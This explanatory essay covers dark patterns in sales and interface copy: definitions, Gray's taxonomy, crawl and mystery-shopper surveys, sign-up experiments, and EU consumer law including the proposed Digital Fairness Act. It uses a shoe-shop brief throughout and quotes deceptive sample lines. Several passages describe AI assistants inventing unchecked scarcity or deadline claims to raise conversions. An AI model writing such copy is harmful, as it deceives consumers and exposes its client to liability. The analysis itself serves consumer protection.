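# Dark patterns in AI-written marketing and interface copy

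## What a dark pattern is, and which ones are made of words

A dark pattern, sometimes called deceptive design, is an interface design or wording that benefits a business by deceiving or pressuring people into choices they would not otherwise make. Examples include countdown clocks that restart when the page reloads, fees that appear on the last screen of a purchase, and subscriptions that take one click to start but a phone call to cancel. Many dark patterns depend on interface copy, the words in a website or app, such as those on buttons, banners, pop-ups, price lines, and error and cancellation messages. Businesses can now have an AI assistant, a system built on a language model, write this copy, and the assistant may produce deceptive wording even when the request doesn't mention deception.

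### A brief from a shoe shop

Suppose an online shoe shop sends an assistant this request:

> We need copy for a spring sale banner, a newsletter pop-up, and the page members see when they cancel our free-delivery club, which costs €4.99 a month. The pop-up offers 10% off to people who join the newsletter, and has a yes button and a no button. We want more orders and fewer people leaving.

Nothing in the brief is improper. Its last sentence is only a request for a higher conversion rate, the share of readers who do what the business wants. But the brief omits the date the sale ends, the number of pairs in stock, the charges at checkout and how a member cancels. A writer who wants the copy to sell will be tempted to invent these details.

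In the banner, "Ends tonight!" is false urgency (a claim or suggestion that time is running out when it is not), unless the sale really does end tonight. "Almost gone" is fake scarcity because nobody has checked whether it is true. Fake scarcity means claiming or suggesting that stock is short or demand is high when it is not, or when nobody has checked. "Trainers from €39" is drip pricing if every order also carries a compulsory €6 handling charge. Drip pricing means advertising a price below the one customers must pay and adding unavoidable charges later in the purchase.

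Confirmshaming means wording the option to refuse so that choosing it feels foolish or shameful. For example, the no button on a pop-up might read "No thanks, I'd rather pay full price." Obstructive cancellation means using wording or steps that make a service harder to leave than to join. For example, a cancellation page might say "To complete your cancellation, please call our team on a weekday morning."

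Whether the first three lines are honest depends on facts about the shop. The same banner would be honest if the sale did close at midnight, six pairs were left and there were no extra charges, but the no button would be just as objectionable.

### Where the term comes from

Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, proposed the name in a blog post of 8 July 2010. Designers already had the word "antipattern" for bad design that comes of laziness or error. Brignull (2010), in *Dark Patterns*, wanted a separate word for designs that someone has crafted with care, and with a good grasp of psychology, to trick people. His first examples included airlines that put insurance in the basket unasked and mailing systems that demand a long-forgotten password before they let anyone unsubscribe. He set aside outright scams as clumsy and easy to identify. He was after the tricks of above-board businesses,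 which is what the shoe shop is. (Wikipedia's *Dark pattern* dates the coinage to 28 July 2010, when Brignull registered darkpatterns.org, but the post is about three weeks older.)

The practice is older than the web. A University of Chicago news article on dark-pattern research gives two earlier examples, the store whose "Going Out of Business" sale never ends and the record club that sold eight albums for a penny. The article describes confirmshaming as one of the tricks peculiar to the internet. Brignull added it to his list only in 2018. By 2023 the list had sixteen entries, including fake urgency, fake scarcity, hidden costs and "hard to cancel". Legislators in the EU and California had also written the term "dark patterns" into law by then.

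People still argue about the name. In a later book chapter, *A primer on design industry terminology*, Brignull prefers "deceptive pattern", but when he works with lawyers he uses "deceptive or manipulative pattern", because some of the patterns deceive nobody. Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024) keep "dark pattern" in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, arguing that no other current term covers deceptive, manipulative and coercive designs together. That seems right for copy, since a name based on deception would leave out the shop's "I'd rather pay full price" button, which causes no false belief.

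Definitions also differ on whether a dark pattern requires intent. Brignull's 2010 description presupposes a crafty designer. Gray and colleagues count a design as a dark pattern if it subverts or impairs a person's ability to choose freely and with adequate information, whatever the designer intended. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) also defines dark patterns by their effect, as designs that benefit the service by coercing, steering or deceiving users into decisions they might not make if fully informed. Marshini Chetty, a co-author, told the University of Chicago that it was unclear, in some cases, whether the people running the sites fully knew they were being deceptive. A definition by effect fits commissioned copy better. An assistant may write "Almost gone" simply because sale banners often contain such lines, and a busy shopkeeper may paste it in unread.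 The shopper then believes something false, even though nobody intended to trick them.

### Five strategies

*Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (2024), a systematic review, found that legal scholars cite Brignull's definition more than any other, and that half the papers it covered do not engage with the separate types of dark pattern. Anyone judging a particular sentence needs those types, because they call for different checks. Checking "Almost gone" requires a stock count, whereas deciding whether a "No" button is insulting requires a judgment about its wording.

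Gray and colleagues offer the most thorough classification. They collected 262 entries from lists of dark patterns by academics, regulators and Brignull. Many were duplicates under different names, and they merged the entries into 65 types (their abstract gives 64) on three levels. The lowest level contains specific executions that someone could point to on a screen. The middle level contains what they call angles of attack, each defined by an expectation it subverts. The top level contains five general strategies that apply in any medium.

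Drip pricing shows how the levels are related. It is one way of "hiding information", which subverts the user's expectation that everything relevant to the choice will be available. Hiding information belongs to the strategy of sneaking. The table lists all five strategies, each with a line the shoe shop might use.

| Strategy | What it does, after Gray and colleagues | A line of copy |
|---|---|---|
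| Interface interference | Favours some actions over others by manipulating the interface, so that the user is confused or misses an option | "Untick this box if you do not want to stop receiving offers." |
| Forced action | Requires an extra or unrelated step before the user can go on | "Create an account to see your delivery cost." |
| Social engineering | Plays on cognitive biases and the wish to follow social norms | "31 people are looking at this boot right now." |
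| Sneaking | Hides, disguises or delays important information | "Trainers from €39" (the €6 handling charge appears at payment) |
| Obstruction | Makes a task harder than it needs to be, to put the user off | "To complete your cancellation, please call our team on a weekday morning." |

False urgency, fake scarcity and confirmshaming fall under social engineering, drip pricing under sneaking, and obstructive cancellation under obstruction. The obstruction pattern closest to obstructive cancellation is the "roach motel", a situation that is easy to get into and difficult to get out of.

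The boundaries between these categories are loose, as Gray and colleagues admit. They put confirmshaming under "shaming" in their diagram, but their written definition calls it a form of "personalization", which uses personal data to shape what someone sees. The shop's "no" button doesn't use any personal data. Their definition of a limited-time message is also wider than false urgency, because it covers any announcement that a deal will end soon without a specific deadline, even if the deal does end soon.

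Classifying dark patterns this way also doesn't explain what is wrong with them. In *What makes a dark pattern... dark?*, Mathur and Mayer (2021) criticized research on dark patterns as mostly descriptive and lacking a conceptual foundation. That foundation has to come from the older question of how one person may properly influence another.

### Persuasion, deception, manipulation and obstruction

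Persuasion gives people reasons, or shows them something attractive, and lets them decide. Mathur and colleagues note that shops sell more when they show several photographs of a product or accept returns, and that neither practice is a dark pattern because neither subverts the buyer's decision. "Our sale ends on Sunday" is also persuasion if it is true. It hurries the reader, but the deadline is a legitimate reason to decide sooner.

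Deception causes a false belief. Mathur and colleagues include misleading statements and omissions as well as plain misstatements. False urgency and fake scarcity deceive through false statements, while drip pricing usually deceives by omission. The shop does sell trainers at €39 before charges, but it leaves out the charges, so the reader believes that €39 will buy a pair.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment, and philosophers have struggled to define it more exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most theories into three families, and the no button is a good test case for them.

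According to one family of views, manipulation bypasses reason altogether. Taken literally, that covers little besides subliminal advertising as popularly imagined. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a milder version, in which manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that a person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. That definition works for many tricks that exploit cognitive biases, but it fails for guilt trips and nagging, which are usually obvious. It also would not count the shop's no button as manipulation, since the insult is printed on the button.

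Trickery accounts do better. On these accounts, a manipulator tries to get someone to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. A button that makes declining a newsletter feel foolish induces an unwarranted emotion, because declining isn't foolish. But peer pressure and nagging often seem manipulative even though they don't induce a faulty mental state.

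Manipulation can also be understood as pressure that penalizes refusal without amounting to coercion. The confirmshaming button barely fits this description, since the penalty is a small humiliation. Most writers who take this view hold only that some manipulation is pressure, and some philosophers accept that manipulation can be either trickery or pressure. The debate is unsettled, but confirmshaming counts as manipulation on both the trickery view and the pressure view.

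A no button must have some label, and perhaps any label steers, but a copywriter is still responsible for choosing a manipulative one when the shop could have used "No thanks". Defenders of "nudges", small deliberate influences on how people choose, have argued that if some framing is unavoidable, there can be no harm in picking one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, a commuter in a subway car so crowded that passengers are bound to bump into one another. Jones uses the crush to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. He is to blame for that bump even though some bumping was inevitable.

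Not every appeal to feeling is manipulation. Graphic pictures of what smoking does are not obviously manipulative, nor is dressing up for an interview. Copy like "You'll want to wear these every day" is ordinary salesmanship.

Obstruction deliberately makes a choice harder to carry out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this "sludge". The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and perverts the way the person decides. Obstruction does interfere with the options. A club member who must phone on a weekday morning to cancel may understand what the shop is doing, want to leave, and still pay for another month.

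*Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of shop components written by AI models, shows a cancellation screen that stresses the benefits a departing member would lose. The study classes the screen as social engineering because it plays on the sense of loss. Arguably, if the list of benefits is accurate and a working cancel button sits beside it, the screen looks closer to persuasion, and it would take exaggeration or a guilt trip to make it a dark pattern.

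### What the words do and what the layout does

Some dark patterns work through visual design or default settings. For example, a shop can make the yes button large and orange and the no button small and grey, or tick the newsletter box in advance. Others consist only of wording, such as the double negative beside the tick box in the table.

The five patterns here rely mostly on words, to different degrees. Confirmshaming is nearly all wording, though a sad picture could have some of the same effect. A countdown combines a phrase ("Offer ends in") with a script that may or may not reset the clock. Drip pricing combines copy that states a headline price with a checkout design that holds back the fee. In obstructive cancellation, the design determines the number of screens, and the wording on each screen can make it clear or unclear how to cancel.

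Mathur and colleagues searched shopping websites with a program that read only text, and from that text they identified 15 types of dark pattern. Confirmshaming was easy to group because so many of the lines begin "No thanks". The method could not detect patterns that depend on style or colour, so their work does not show what share of all dark patterns is verbal.

Careful wording can't prevent dark patterns that depend on layout. The assistant can write a plain "No thanks", and the shop can still print it in pale grey at the bottom of the pop-up. Layout can't correct a false claim either. If the sale runs until June, "Ends tonight!" is false however the shop displays it.

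### Client, assistant and reader

Commissioned copy involves three parties. The client is the person or firm that asks for the copy, here the shoe shop. It knows, or can find out, when the sale ends and what the checkout adds, and it gains from every order.

The assistant writing the copy usually cannot check any of this. It works from the request and sometimes a system prompt, the standing instructions that a firm gives an AI model before any individual request. The system prompt can also include a sales goal. Chen and colleagues put rules such as "Maximize conversion rate" there for some of their tests. A copywriter on the shop's staff could count the boots in the stockroom, but an assistant with no access to the stock records has to ask, leave the number out, or make it up.

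The reader is the consumer who will see the copy. The client and the assistant settle the wording without asking the reader, who therefore has no chance to object. Chen and colleagues, following earlier work by Mathur, list the harms to this person as lost money, lost privacy, and wasted time and attention. At the shoe shop, the reader might pay more for a pair of trainers than the price on the banner, give up an email address out of embarrassment, and spend a morning on hold. A reader who sees "Almost gone" under a pair of boots can't tell whether the shop counted them or the assistant guessed.

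## How common dark patterns are and how much they change decisions

In a 2019 survey of English-language shopping websites, Mathur and colleagues found at least one dark pattern on 1,254 of 11,286 sites, or 11.1%. The most frequent pattern they recorded was low-stock messages such as "Almost gone". Later surveys by consumer authorities and the European Commission have produced rates between 37% and 97%. The rates differ mainly because the researchers examined different sites and looked for different things, and none of the figures describes the web as a whole.

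### Where the 11% figure comes from

Mathur and colleagues began in 2018 with a traffic-ranking company's list of 361,102 popular websites. A commercial classifier identified 46,569 that sold products, and a language filter narrowed these to 19,455 in English. A web crawler (a program that visits pages automatically) then found product pages on 11,286 of the sites and collected up to five from each, 53,180 in all. On each page, a second crawler chose a size or colour, added the product to the cart and went to the checkout, saving the text that appeared along the way.

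The crawl produced about 13 million pieces of text. Removing duplicates left 1.3 million, which software sorted into 10,277 clusters of similar wording. One researcher scanned these and kept 1,768 for a closer look. Two researchers then coded a sample of 200 clusters to see whether they agreed on what counted as a dark pattern. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. After the team settled the disagreements, one person judged the remaining clusters.

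Mathur and colleagues counted 1,818 instances of 15 types of dark pattern. The table lists the types by frequency, with figures from their project's website.

| Type | What the site does | Instances | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-stock message | Says that few items are left | 632 | 581 |
| Countdown timer | Counts down to the end of a deal | 393 | 361 |
| Activity message | Reports what other shoppers are viewing or buying | 313 | 264 |
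| Confirmshaming | Words the refusal so as to shame the user | 169 | 164 |
| Limited-time message | Says a deal will end soon but gives no deadline | 88 | 84 |
| Pressured selling | Preselects or pushes dearer versions and extras | 67 | 62 |
| High-demand message | Says a product is likely to sell out | 47 | 43 |
| Hard to cancel | Takes sign-ups online but cancellations only by phone or email | 31 | 31 |
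| Visual interference | Uses style to steer the choice | 25 | 24 |
| Hidden subscription | Presents a recurring fee as a single payment or free trial | 14 | 13 |
| Testimonials of uncertain origin | Prints praise without saying where it came from | 12 | 12 |
| Trick questions | Confuses the user about what a choice means | 9 | 9 |
| Sneak into basket | Adds products that nobody asked for | 7 | 7 |
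| Forced enrolment | Demands an account or personal data before the user can go on | 6 | 6 |
| Hidden costs | Reveals a new charge just before payment | 5 | 5 |

Scarcity and urgency messages make up 1,160 of the 1,818 cases, nearly two thirds. Drip pricing is rare, with only five cases of hidden costs. In one of them, a flower seller disclosed a $2.99 "Care & Handling" charge at the last step of checkout.

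Mathur and colleagues call their total a lower bound. The crawler read only text, and only on product, cart and checkout pages, so it never opened an account page or tried to cancel a subscription. In a test on 100 product pages, it reached the checkout on only 66. On another 14 it filled the cart but got no further, often because the product needed complicated choices, such as the dimensions of a rug. Since late charges appear at the end of a purchase, the count of five is weak evidence of how common drip pricing is. The study may also have missed unusual wording, such as an inventive insult on a refusal button, because the clustering ignored any word that occurred in fewer than 100 pieces of text.

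The total may also be too high as a measure of dishonest copy, because Mathur and colleagues counted countdowns and low-stock messages whether or not they were false. A truthful message that three pairs were left could be among the 632 low-stock messages. When they looked separately for deceptive behaviour, they identified 234 instances on 183 sites. Their 11.1% is therefore a minimum for dark patterns as they define them, but not for sites that make false claims.

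More popular sites were more likely to have dark patterns, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between position on the popularity list and the share of sites affected. Shops in 2019 could already get deceptive messages without writing them. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 outside companies that gave shops the means to put dark patterns on their pages, and two of these companies openly advertised practices that allow deceptive messages.

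### Why other surveys find so many more

The highest rate comes from the European Commission's *Behavioural study on unfair commercial practices in the digital environment* (2023), which reports research from 2022. Mystery shoppers, who use a service as ordinary customers would and record what happens, found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers. The five most common were hidden information or false hierarchy (making one option look more important than another), preselection, nagging, difficult cancellation and forced registration. Francisco Lupiáñez-Villanueva, who led the study, works at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, whose account, *A rise in unfair online commercial practices in the European Union*, adds that traders of all sizes use these practices.

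Dark patterns were almost as common in a review of subscription sellers. The International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network (ICPEN), a body of national authorities, ran the review from 29 January to 2 February 2024. Officials from 27 authorities in 26 countries examined the websites and apps of 642 traders. ICPEN (2024) reported at least one dark pattern at 75.7% of the traders and two or more at 66.8%. In its own announcement, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, called these "possible" dark patterns on "selected" sites and did not report whether any of the practices broke the law.

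A narrower European sweep gave a lower rate. National authorities checked 399 online shops for three practices: fake countdown timers, designs that steer people towards a purchase or subscription, and hidden information. The European Commission announced in January 2023 that 148 shops (37%) used at least one. Seventy shops hid information, such as details about delivery costs or a cheaper option, and 23 of them did so to draw people into a subscription. The authorities also checked the apps of 102 of the shops and found one of the three practices in 27.

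The surveys sampled different kinds of businesses, so the figures of 11%, 37%, 76% and 97% don't show that dark patterns have been spreading. ICPEN chose traders that sell subscriptions, which can hide renewal terms or make cancelling difficult, while most shops in the crawl simply sold products. The Commission's mystery shoppers went to the most popular services, and Mathur and colleagues found that the most popular shops were the most likely to use dark patterns.

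The two studies also looked for different things. Nagging is third on the Commission's list but has no row in the crawl's table. Forced registration is fifth, whereas the crawler found forced enrolment on six sites out of more than 11,000. A program collecting text along one route to the checkout mostly misses pre-ticked boxes and repeated requests, which a person would notice.

A longer checklist would raise the reported rate even on the same sites, because all these surveys report the share of sites with *at least one* dark pattern. If each practice on a list occurs on 20% of sites, independently of the others, a surveyor who checks for three practices will find at least one on about 49% of sites (1 − 0.8³). A surveyor who checks for ten will find at least one on about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

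The crawl is the most useful of the four for commissioned copy, despite its age, because it counted wording. The Commission's 97% can include a site because of a preselected box, even if every sentence on the page is fair.

### An unwanted subscription

A dark pattern can be common without changing people's decisions. For example, a shop might print "Almost gone" under every boot and sell no more boots. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2019; published in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* in 2021) describes the experiments that test this effect most directly. Luguri and Strahilevitz tried to sell representative samples of American consumers a data protection plan of doubtful value.

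In the first experiment, participants answered questions about privacy and then received an offer for the plan, which was free at first but later had a monthly fee. The control group saw a plain choice to accept or decline, and 11.3% accepted.

In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, a second group saw mild dark patterns. The accept button included the word "recommended", and the only other button led to more options. People who pressed that button could decline by selecting a statement that they did not want to protect their data, and then had to give a reason. In this group 25.8% accepted, more than twice the control rate. If the control group shows what people would have done when asked plainly, the dark patterns caused more than half of the sign-ups in this group.

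The aggressive version added screens of information that people had to sit through before they could decline, and a confusing question at the end. It raised acceptance to 41.9%, almost four times the control rate. It also made people angry, while the mild version produced no comparable backlash. This suggests that the market may not punish mild dark patterns, since a business can use them to more than double its sign-ups and hear few complaints. The price of the plan had little effect on whether people who saw dark patterns accepted it. Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild version than well-educated ones.

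These figures describe bundles of tactics, and they can't show which tactic did the work. Luguri and Strahilevitz therefore separated the tactics in a second experiment, again with a data protection plan:

- Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were the most effective.
- Loaded language (which includes confirmshaming) and claims that other people had signed up worked moderately well.
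- Messages telling people to act now did not increase sign-ups.

The patterns that changed people's decisions most were those that stopped them from understanding an offer or getting out of it, while urging them to hurry had no effect.

### Ordinary shopping

Other experiments have found that urgency messages do influence what people buy. In *Unintended consumption*, Koh and Seah (2023) tested four messages on 195 volunteers aged 19 to 53: low stock, other shoppers' activity, a countdown timer and a limited-time offer. Participants were significantly more likely to choose products that carried one of these messages. The limited-time message, which is close to what Luguri and Strahilevitz call "act now", had the strongest effect. Older participants tended to be more susceptible.

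The two results may be compatible, because the studies tested different decisions. Luguri and Strahilevitz offered people something that few of them wanted, and telling people to hurry is unlikely to make them want it. Koh and Seah measured which products people selected. A shopper who has already decided to buy a kettle but is hesitating between two may well choose the one marked "limited time only". I would not put much weight on the ranking of the four messages, because other experiments have found claims about quantity stronger than claims about time, or no difference between them.

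*Dark patterns in online shopping* reports two further experiments. In the first, people considered a single product in an imaginary online shop, and every dark pattern tested increased their impulse to buy relative to a control. The participants weren't spending money, however, and there is some evidence that the effects vary among real shops. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, a research magazine, scarcity messages make people buy more often in flash sales, where customers have come for a bargain, but it is less clear that they do so in ordinary retail. The review adds that these messages can also lower sales, because someone who sees that only a few items are left may buy fewer than they wanted.

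A small eye-tracking study suggests that people may be worst at noticing the patterns that influence them most. *Evaluating the Impact of Dark Patterns*, a student project by Ellefi, Masoudifard and colleagues at Télécom Paris, asked 20 people to pick an air fryer for up to €90 on the French website of the discount retailer Temu, disguised as "TelecomShop". One group used a version with five dark patterns amplified. Inflated original prices and messages such as "1 LEFT!" were part of the page, while a prize wheel, a request for personal details and advertisements for other products appeared as pop-ups. The control group's version had none of the five.

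People in the first group ranked the pop-ups as the most manipulative, and nearly half of the participants closed them at once. The group ranked the inflated discounts and scarcity messages as less manipulative but said these had influenced their purchases more. One participant called a price that had supposedly fallen from €220 to €81 "perfect".

Ellefi and colleagues found that patterns that seemed more manipulative felt less influential, with a correlation of −0.85, but this can't establish that the tricks people notice are not the ones that work. The correlation rests on about half a dozen patterns, and on people's own accounts of what had influenced them in a simulated purchase with no money at stake. As Ellefi and colleagues mention, someone who has recognised a trick may prefer to say that it had no effect. The eye-tracking doesn't resolve this, since it led to no clear conclusion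 about how aware people were of the discounts and scarcity messages.

*SusBench* (2025) offers some support, although its main purpose was to test AI agents that operate websites on a user's behalf. Twenty-nine people also took part. The researchers added nine kinds of dark pattern to real consumer websites by altering the pages' code. Both people and agents were most susceptible to preselection, trick wording and hidden information, and they resisted more overt patterns better. Trick wording and hidden information were also among the strongest patterns in Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment.

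### Wording alone, and the null results

Judging from the mild version of the data protection offer, a copywriter can bring about much of this without a designer. That version had an extra screen and a request for reasons, but it consisted mostly of labels: "recommended" on one button, a vague phrase on another, and a refusal that made the person sound careless. An assistant could write all of them in a few seconds. The second experiment is better evidence because it isolated loaded language, which had a moderate effect. Trick questions, which also depend on wording, had a larger effect.

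Together with the crawl, these results suggest that the most common patterns are not the most effective. The crawl found low-stock messages and countdowns most often, but pressure to act now did not help sell the data protection plan in the experiment. Trick questions were among the most effective tactics in the experiment, yet the crawl found them on only nine sites. This is partly an artefact, because trick questions tend to appear beside tick boxes late in a purchase, a stage the crawler often did not reach. But scarcity messages are also easy to write and add to every product, and shops may use them out of habit without measuring whether they help.

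The null result for urgency is worth taking seriously, though it concerns only one service that few people wanted. Even when a false deadline doesn't change a reader's decision, it does harm by misleading them about when a sale ends.

Teaching people to recognise dark patterns may not help them much. Koh and Seah tested two kinds of awareness training, a video and an activity, and found no clear evidence that either worked, though with 195 participants they could have missed a modest benefit. Ellefi and colleagues, with far fewer participants, compared a version of a site that used dark patterns with a control version. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, including the greater confusion and pressure that people reported in the dark version. The only questionnaire item with a significant difference was about whether the site displayed fake or deceptive information. People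 who used the dark version gave it an average of 4.0 out of 5, against 2.4 in the control group.

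## What EU and US law prohibits

EU and US law both prohibit copy that deceives consumers about something that matters to their choice, such as a price or a deadline. They differ over copy that pressures people without deceiving them. Neither has a single law on dark patterns that binds every business, although the European Commission proposed one in November 2026. For now, the rules that apply are mainly general ones on unfair selling, and whether copy breaks them often depends on how likely it is to change a decision.

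### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, is the EU law that deals most directly with dark patterns. Article 25 forbids providers of online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces "in a way that deceives or manipulates" users or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions.

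The term "dark patterns" appears in recital 67, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read the law. It covers practices that distort or impair choice "either on purpose or in effect", so a platform can't excuse itself by showing that nobody meant to trick users. The recital's examples include asking again for a choice the user has already made, and making a service significantly more cumbersome to cancel than to join. Under the recital, legitimate advertising practices that comply with EU law are not in themselves dark patterns.

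Article 25 has little effect on the shoe shop because it binds only online platforms, which are services that store and publish their users' material, such as social networks and marketplaces. A shop that sells its own stock is not a platform. Most platforms with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of €10 million or less are also exempt.

Much of the sales copy on even large marketplaces falls outside Article 25, because Article 25(2) exempts practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. For example, telling shoppers that only two pairs are left is a way of promoting a product to consumers, which the Directive regulates. It is somewhat unclear whether "covered" refers to every practice within the Directive's scope or only to those the Directive prohibits. On the first reading, neither law would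 prohibit a manipulative button that is within the Directive's scope but allowed by it.

Article 25 still applies to how platforms describe themselves and their users. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for breaches that included the deceptive design of its blue checkmark, which users could take as a sign that X had verified an account.

### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

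Most shop copy falls under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It governs how businesses promote, sell and supply products to consumers in any medium, and each member state has written it into national law.

Under the Directive's general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort consumers' behaviour. Professional diligence is the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from an honest trader. Material distortion means using a practice to "appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision", so that the consumer makes a different decision than they otherwise would have.

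Courts in the EU judge a commercial practice by its likely effect on an average consumer, someone reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that cognitive biases may impair even this consumer's decisions. But it refused to treat offering a loan alongside an unrelated insurance policy as unfair in all circumstances. A consumer authority can therefore cite the psychology of dark patterns, but it still has to show that the particular practice was likely to change a decision.

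More specific rules cover misleading copy. Copy is a misleading action if it gives false information, or deceives through its overall presentation even when every fact is correct, and is likely to change a decision. This includes misleading claims about a product's availability, price or special price advantage, so "Almost gone" and "Ends tonight!" both qualify if they are false.

Good faith is no defence to a misleading action under EU law. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), a travel agency's brochure said that certain hotels were available only through the agency on particular dates. The hotels had agreed to this by contract but broke the agreement. The Court of Justice held that when information is false and likely to affect consumers' decisions, an authority or competitor need not also prove a lack of professional diligence. A shopkeeper who trusts a claim about stock levels that an AI assistant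 made up has a weaker excuse than the agency, which had relied on a contract.

Article 12 of the Directive also lets courts and authorities demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader can't supply enough. A shop that prints "Almost gone" without a stock count could therefore lose a case even if its stock was low.

A misleading omission leaves out information the average consumer needs, or gives it unclearly or too late, in a way likely to change a decision. When an advertisement gives enough detail for someone to buy, this information includes the full price with taxes and delivery charges, or a warning that further charges may apply if the trader can't reasonably calculate them in advance. The shop knows in advance that every order carries a €6 handling charge, so it has no good reason to leave the charge out of "Trainers from €39".

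Aggressive practices significantly impair a consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. When courts decide whether a practice is aggressive, they consider any onerous or disproportionate barrier the trader imposes on consumers who want to end a contract. For example, a club may be imposing such a barrier if people can join online but can leave only by phoning on a weekday morning.

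The insulting "no" button is harder to classify as undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure. In *Orange Polska* (2019), a case about couriers who brought phone contracts for customers to sign on the spot, the Court of Justice described undue influence as pressure that forcibly conditions the consumer's will. A button that reads "No thanks, I'd rather pay full price" is rude, but a court may doubt that a shoe shop has much power over a visitor who can close the browser window.

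Another complication is that the pop-up asks for an email address rather than a purchase. EU courts read "transactional decision" broadly enough to include deciding to enter a shop, but it is less certain that the term covers signing up for a newsletter. The GDPR may be a better basis for a complaint, since it requires consent to the use of personal data to be freely given.

These arguments don't arise for the practices listed in Annex I, the Directive's blacklist, because those are unfair in all circumstances. One entry prohibits falsely stating that a product, or particular terms, will be available only for a very limited time to get an immediate decision. This covers "Ends tonight!" on a sale that runs until June. Another prohibits explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in danger if they don't buy. This is the closest entry to confirmshaming, but it doesn't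 cover the shop's button, which doesn't mention the trader's job or livelihood.

Blacklisting a practice matters because its effect on decisions can be hard to prove. A trader could cite Luguri and Strahilevitz's null result for urgency messages to argue that its false deadline changed nobody's mind. That argument does not help against the blacklist entry on false time limits, which does not require proof that any consumer decided differently.

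### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the Directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. The regulation would apply directly in every member state, so consumers would have one text instead of the 27 national versions that implement the Directive. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026), it would keep the general test, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and the blacklist.

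The draft Digital Fairness Act's main addition for interface copy is Article 10, a general ban on dark patterns. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) summarizes it as a ban on designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but Article 10 would apply to every trader that targets EU consumers, and a likelihood of deception would be enough to breach it.

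Part III of Annex I would blacklist particular dark patterns. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) and CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* both put the number at ten. The fullest list, in Mediafax's *Abonamente greu de anulat, reduceri false și notificări înșelătoare*, comes from a draft that Euronews saw before publication, so the wording may not match the Commission's final text.

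Several accounts of the published proposal, including Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) and an article in the National Law Review, describe some of the same entries. The table pairs the ten draft entries with copy the shoe shop might use and names an account of the published proposal that describes a matching practice.

| Entry in the leaked draft | Possible copy at the shoe shop | Matching account after publication |
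|---|---|---|
| Making a subscription disproportionately harder to cancel than to start | "To complete your cancellation, please call our team on a weekday morning." | National Law Review |
| Hiding prices or automatic-renewal terms | "Join our free-delivery club" (the €4.99 monthly charge is behind a link) | None |
| Falsely suggesting that there is no alternative | "Join the club to continue" (when anyone can order without joining) | CIOtrends |
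| False or unqualified claims about availability or popularity | "Almost gone" | Legal 500 |
| Repeated warnings about limited stock during checkout | "Still only 2 left!" on each screen before payment | None |
| Preselected options that add products or quantities | "Add a shoe-care kit" (already ticked) | Legal 500 |
| Presenting refusal as the wrong choice | "No thanks, I'd rather pay full price." | Legal 500 |
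| Repeatedly pressing consumers to change a choice they have made | "Are you sure you don't want 10% off?" after each refusal | Uncertain |
| Confusing double negatives | "Untick this box if you do not want to stop receiving offers." | Legal 500 |
| False notifications that someone has contacted the user | "You have 1 new message" (it is an advertisement) | Legal 500 |

The eighth entry is uncertain because William Fry's phrase "onerous steps to change a choice" could mean repeated pressure or difficult cancellation. The later accounts give examples rather than complete lists, so the two rows marked "None" don't mean that the Commission removed those entries.

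Mediafax reports a ban on "unqualified" claims about stock, while Legal 500's article of 26 November describes the published entry as covering "false or ambiguous" ones. Either version could cover a vague claim like "Almost gone", even if nobody can call it strictly false. "Six pairs left in size 39", based on a live stock count, would be much safer.

The scope of the entry on refusals is also unclear. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives "I don't like good deals" as an example of the shaming that the Act would ban, and that example fits easily. But it also gives "We're sad to see you go", as does William Fry. Expressing regret doesn't by itself present leaving as a mistake. Shops often print that sentence on cancellation pages, so many pages would need rewriting if the final law banned it. A court might instead consider what surrounds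 the sentence, such as a list of losses or a hidden cancel button.

None of the ten entries is specifically about false deadlines, although press coverage mentions fake countdowns. The existing blacklist entry on limited-time claims would carry over and continue to apply to them.

Lawyers disagree about which part of Annex I would contain the drip pricing ban. Legal 500's article of 26 November puts it among the dark patterns in Part III, whereas Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) puts it in Part I, with other misleading practices. The leaked draft also treated it separately from the ten dark patterns, which favours Part I. The placement makes no difference to the shop, since everything in Annex I is unfair in all circumstances. According to William Fry, the first price consumers see would have to include every unavoidable and foreseeable fee, although charges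 that depend on the details of the transaction would be exempt.

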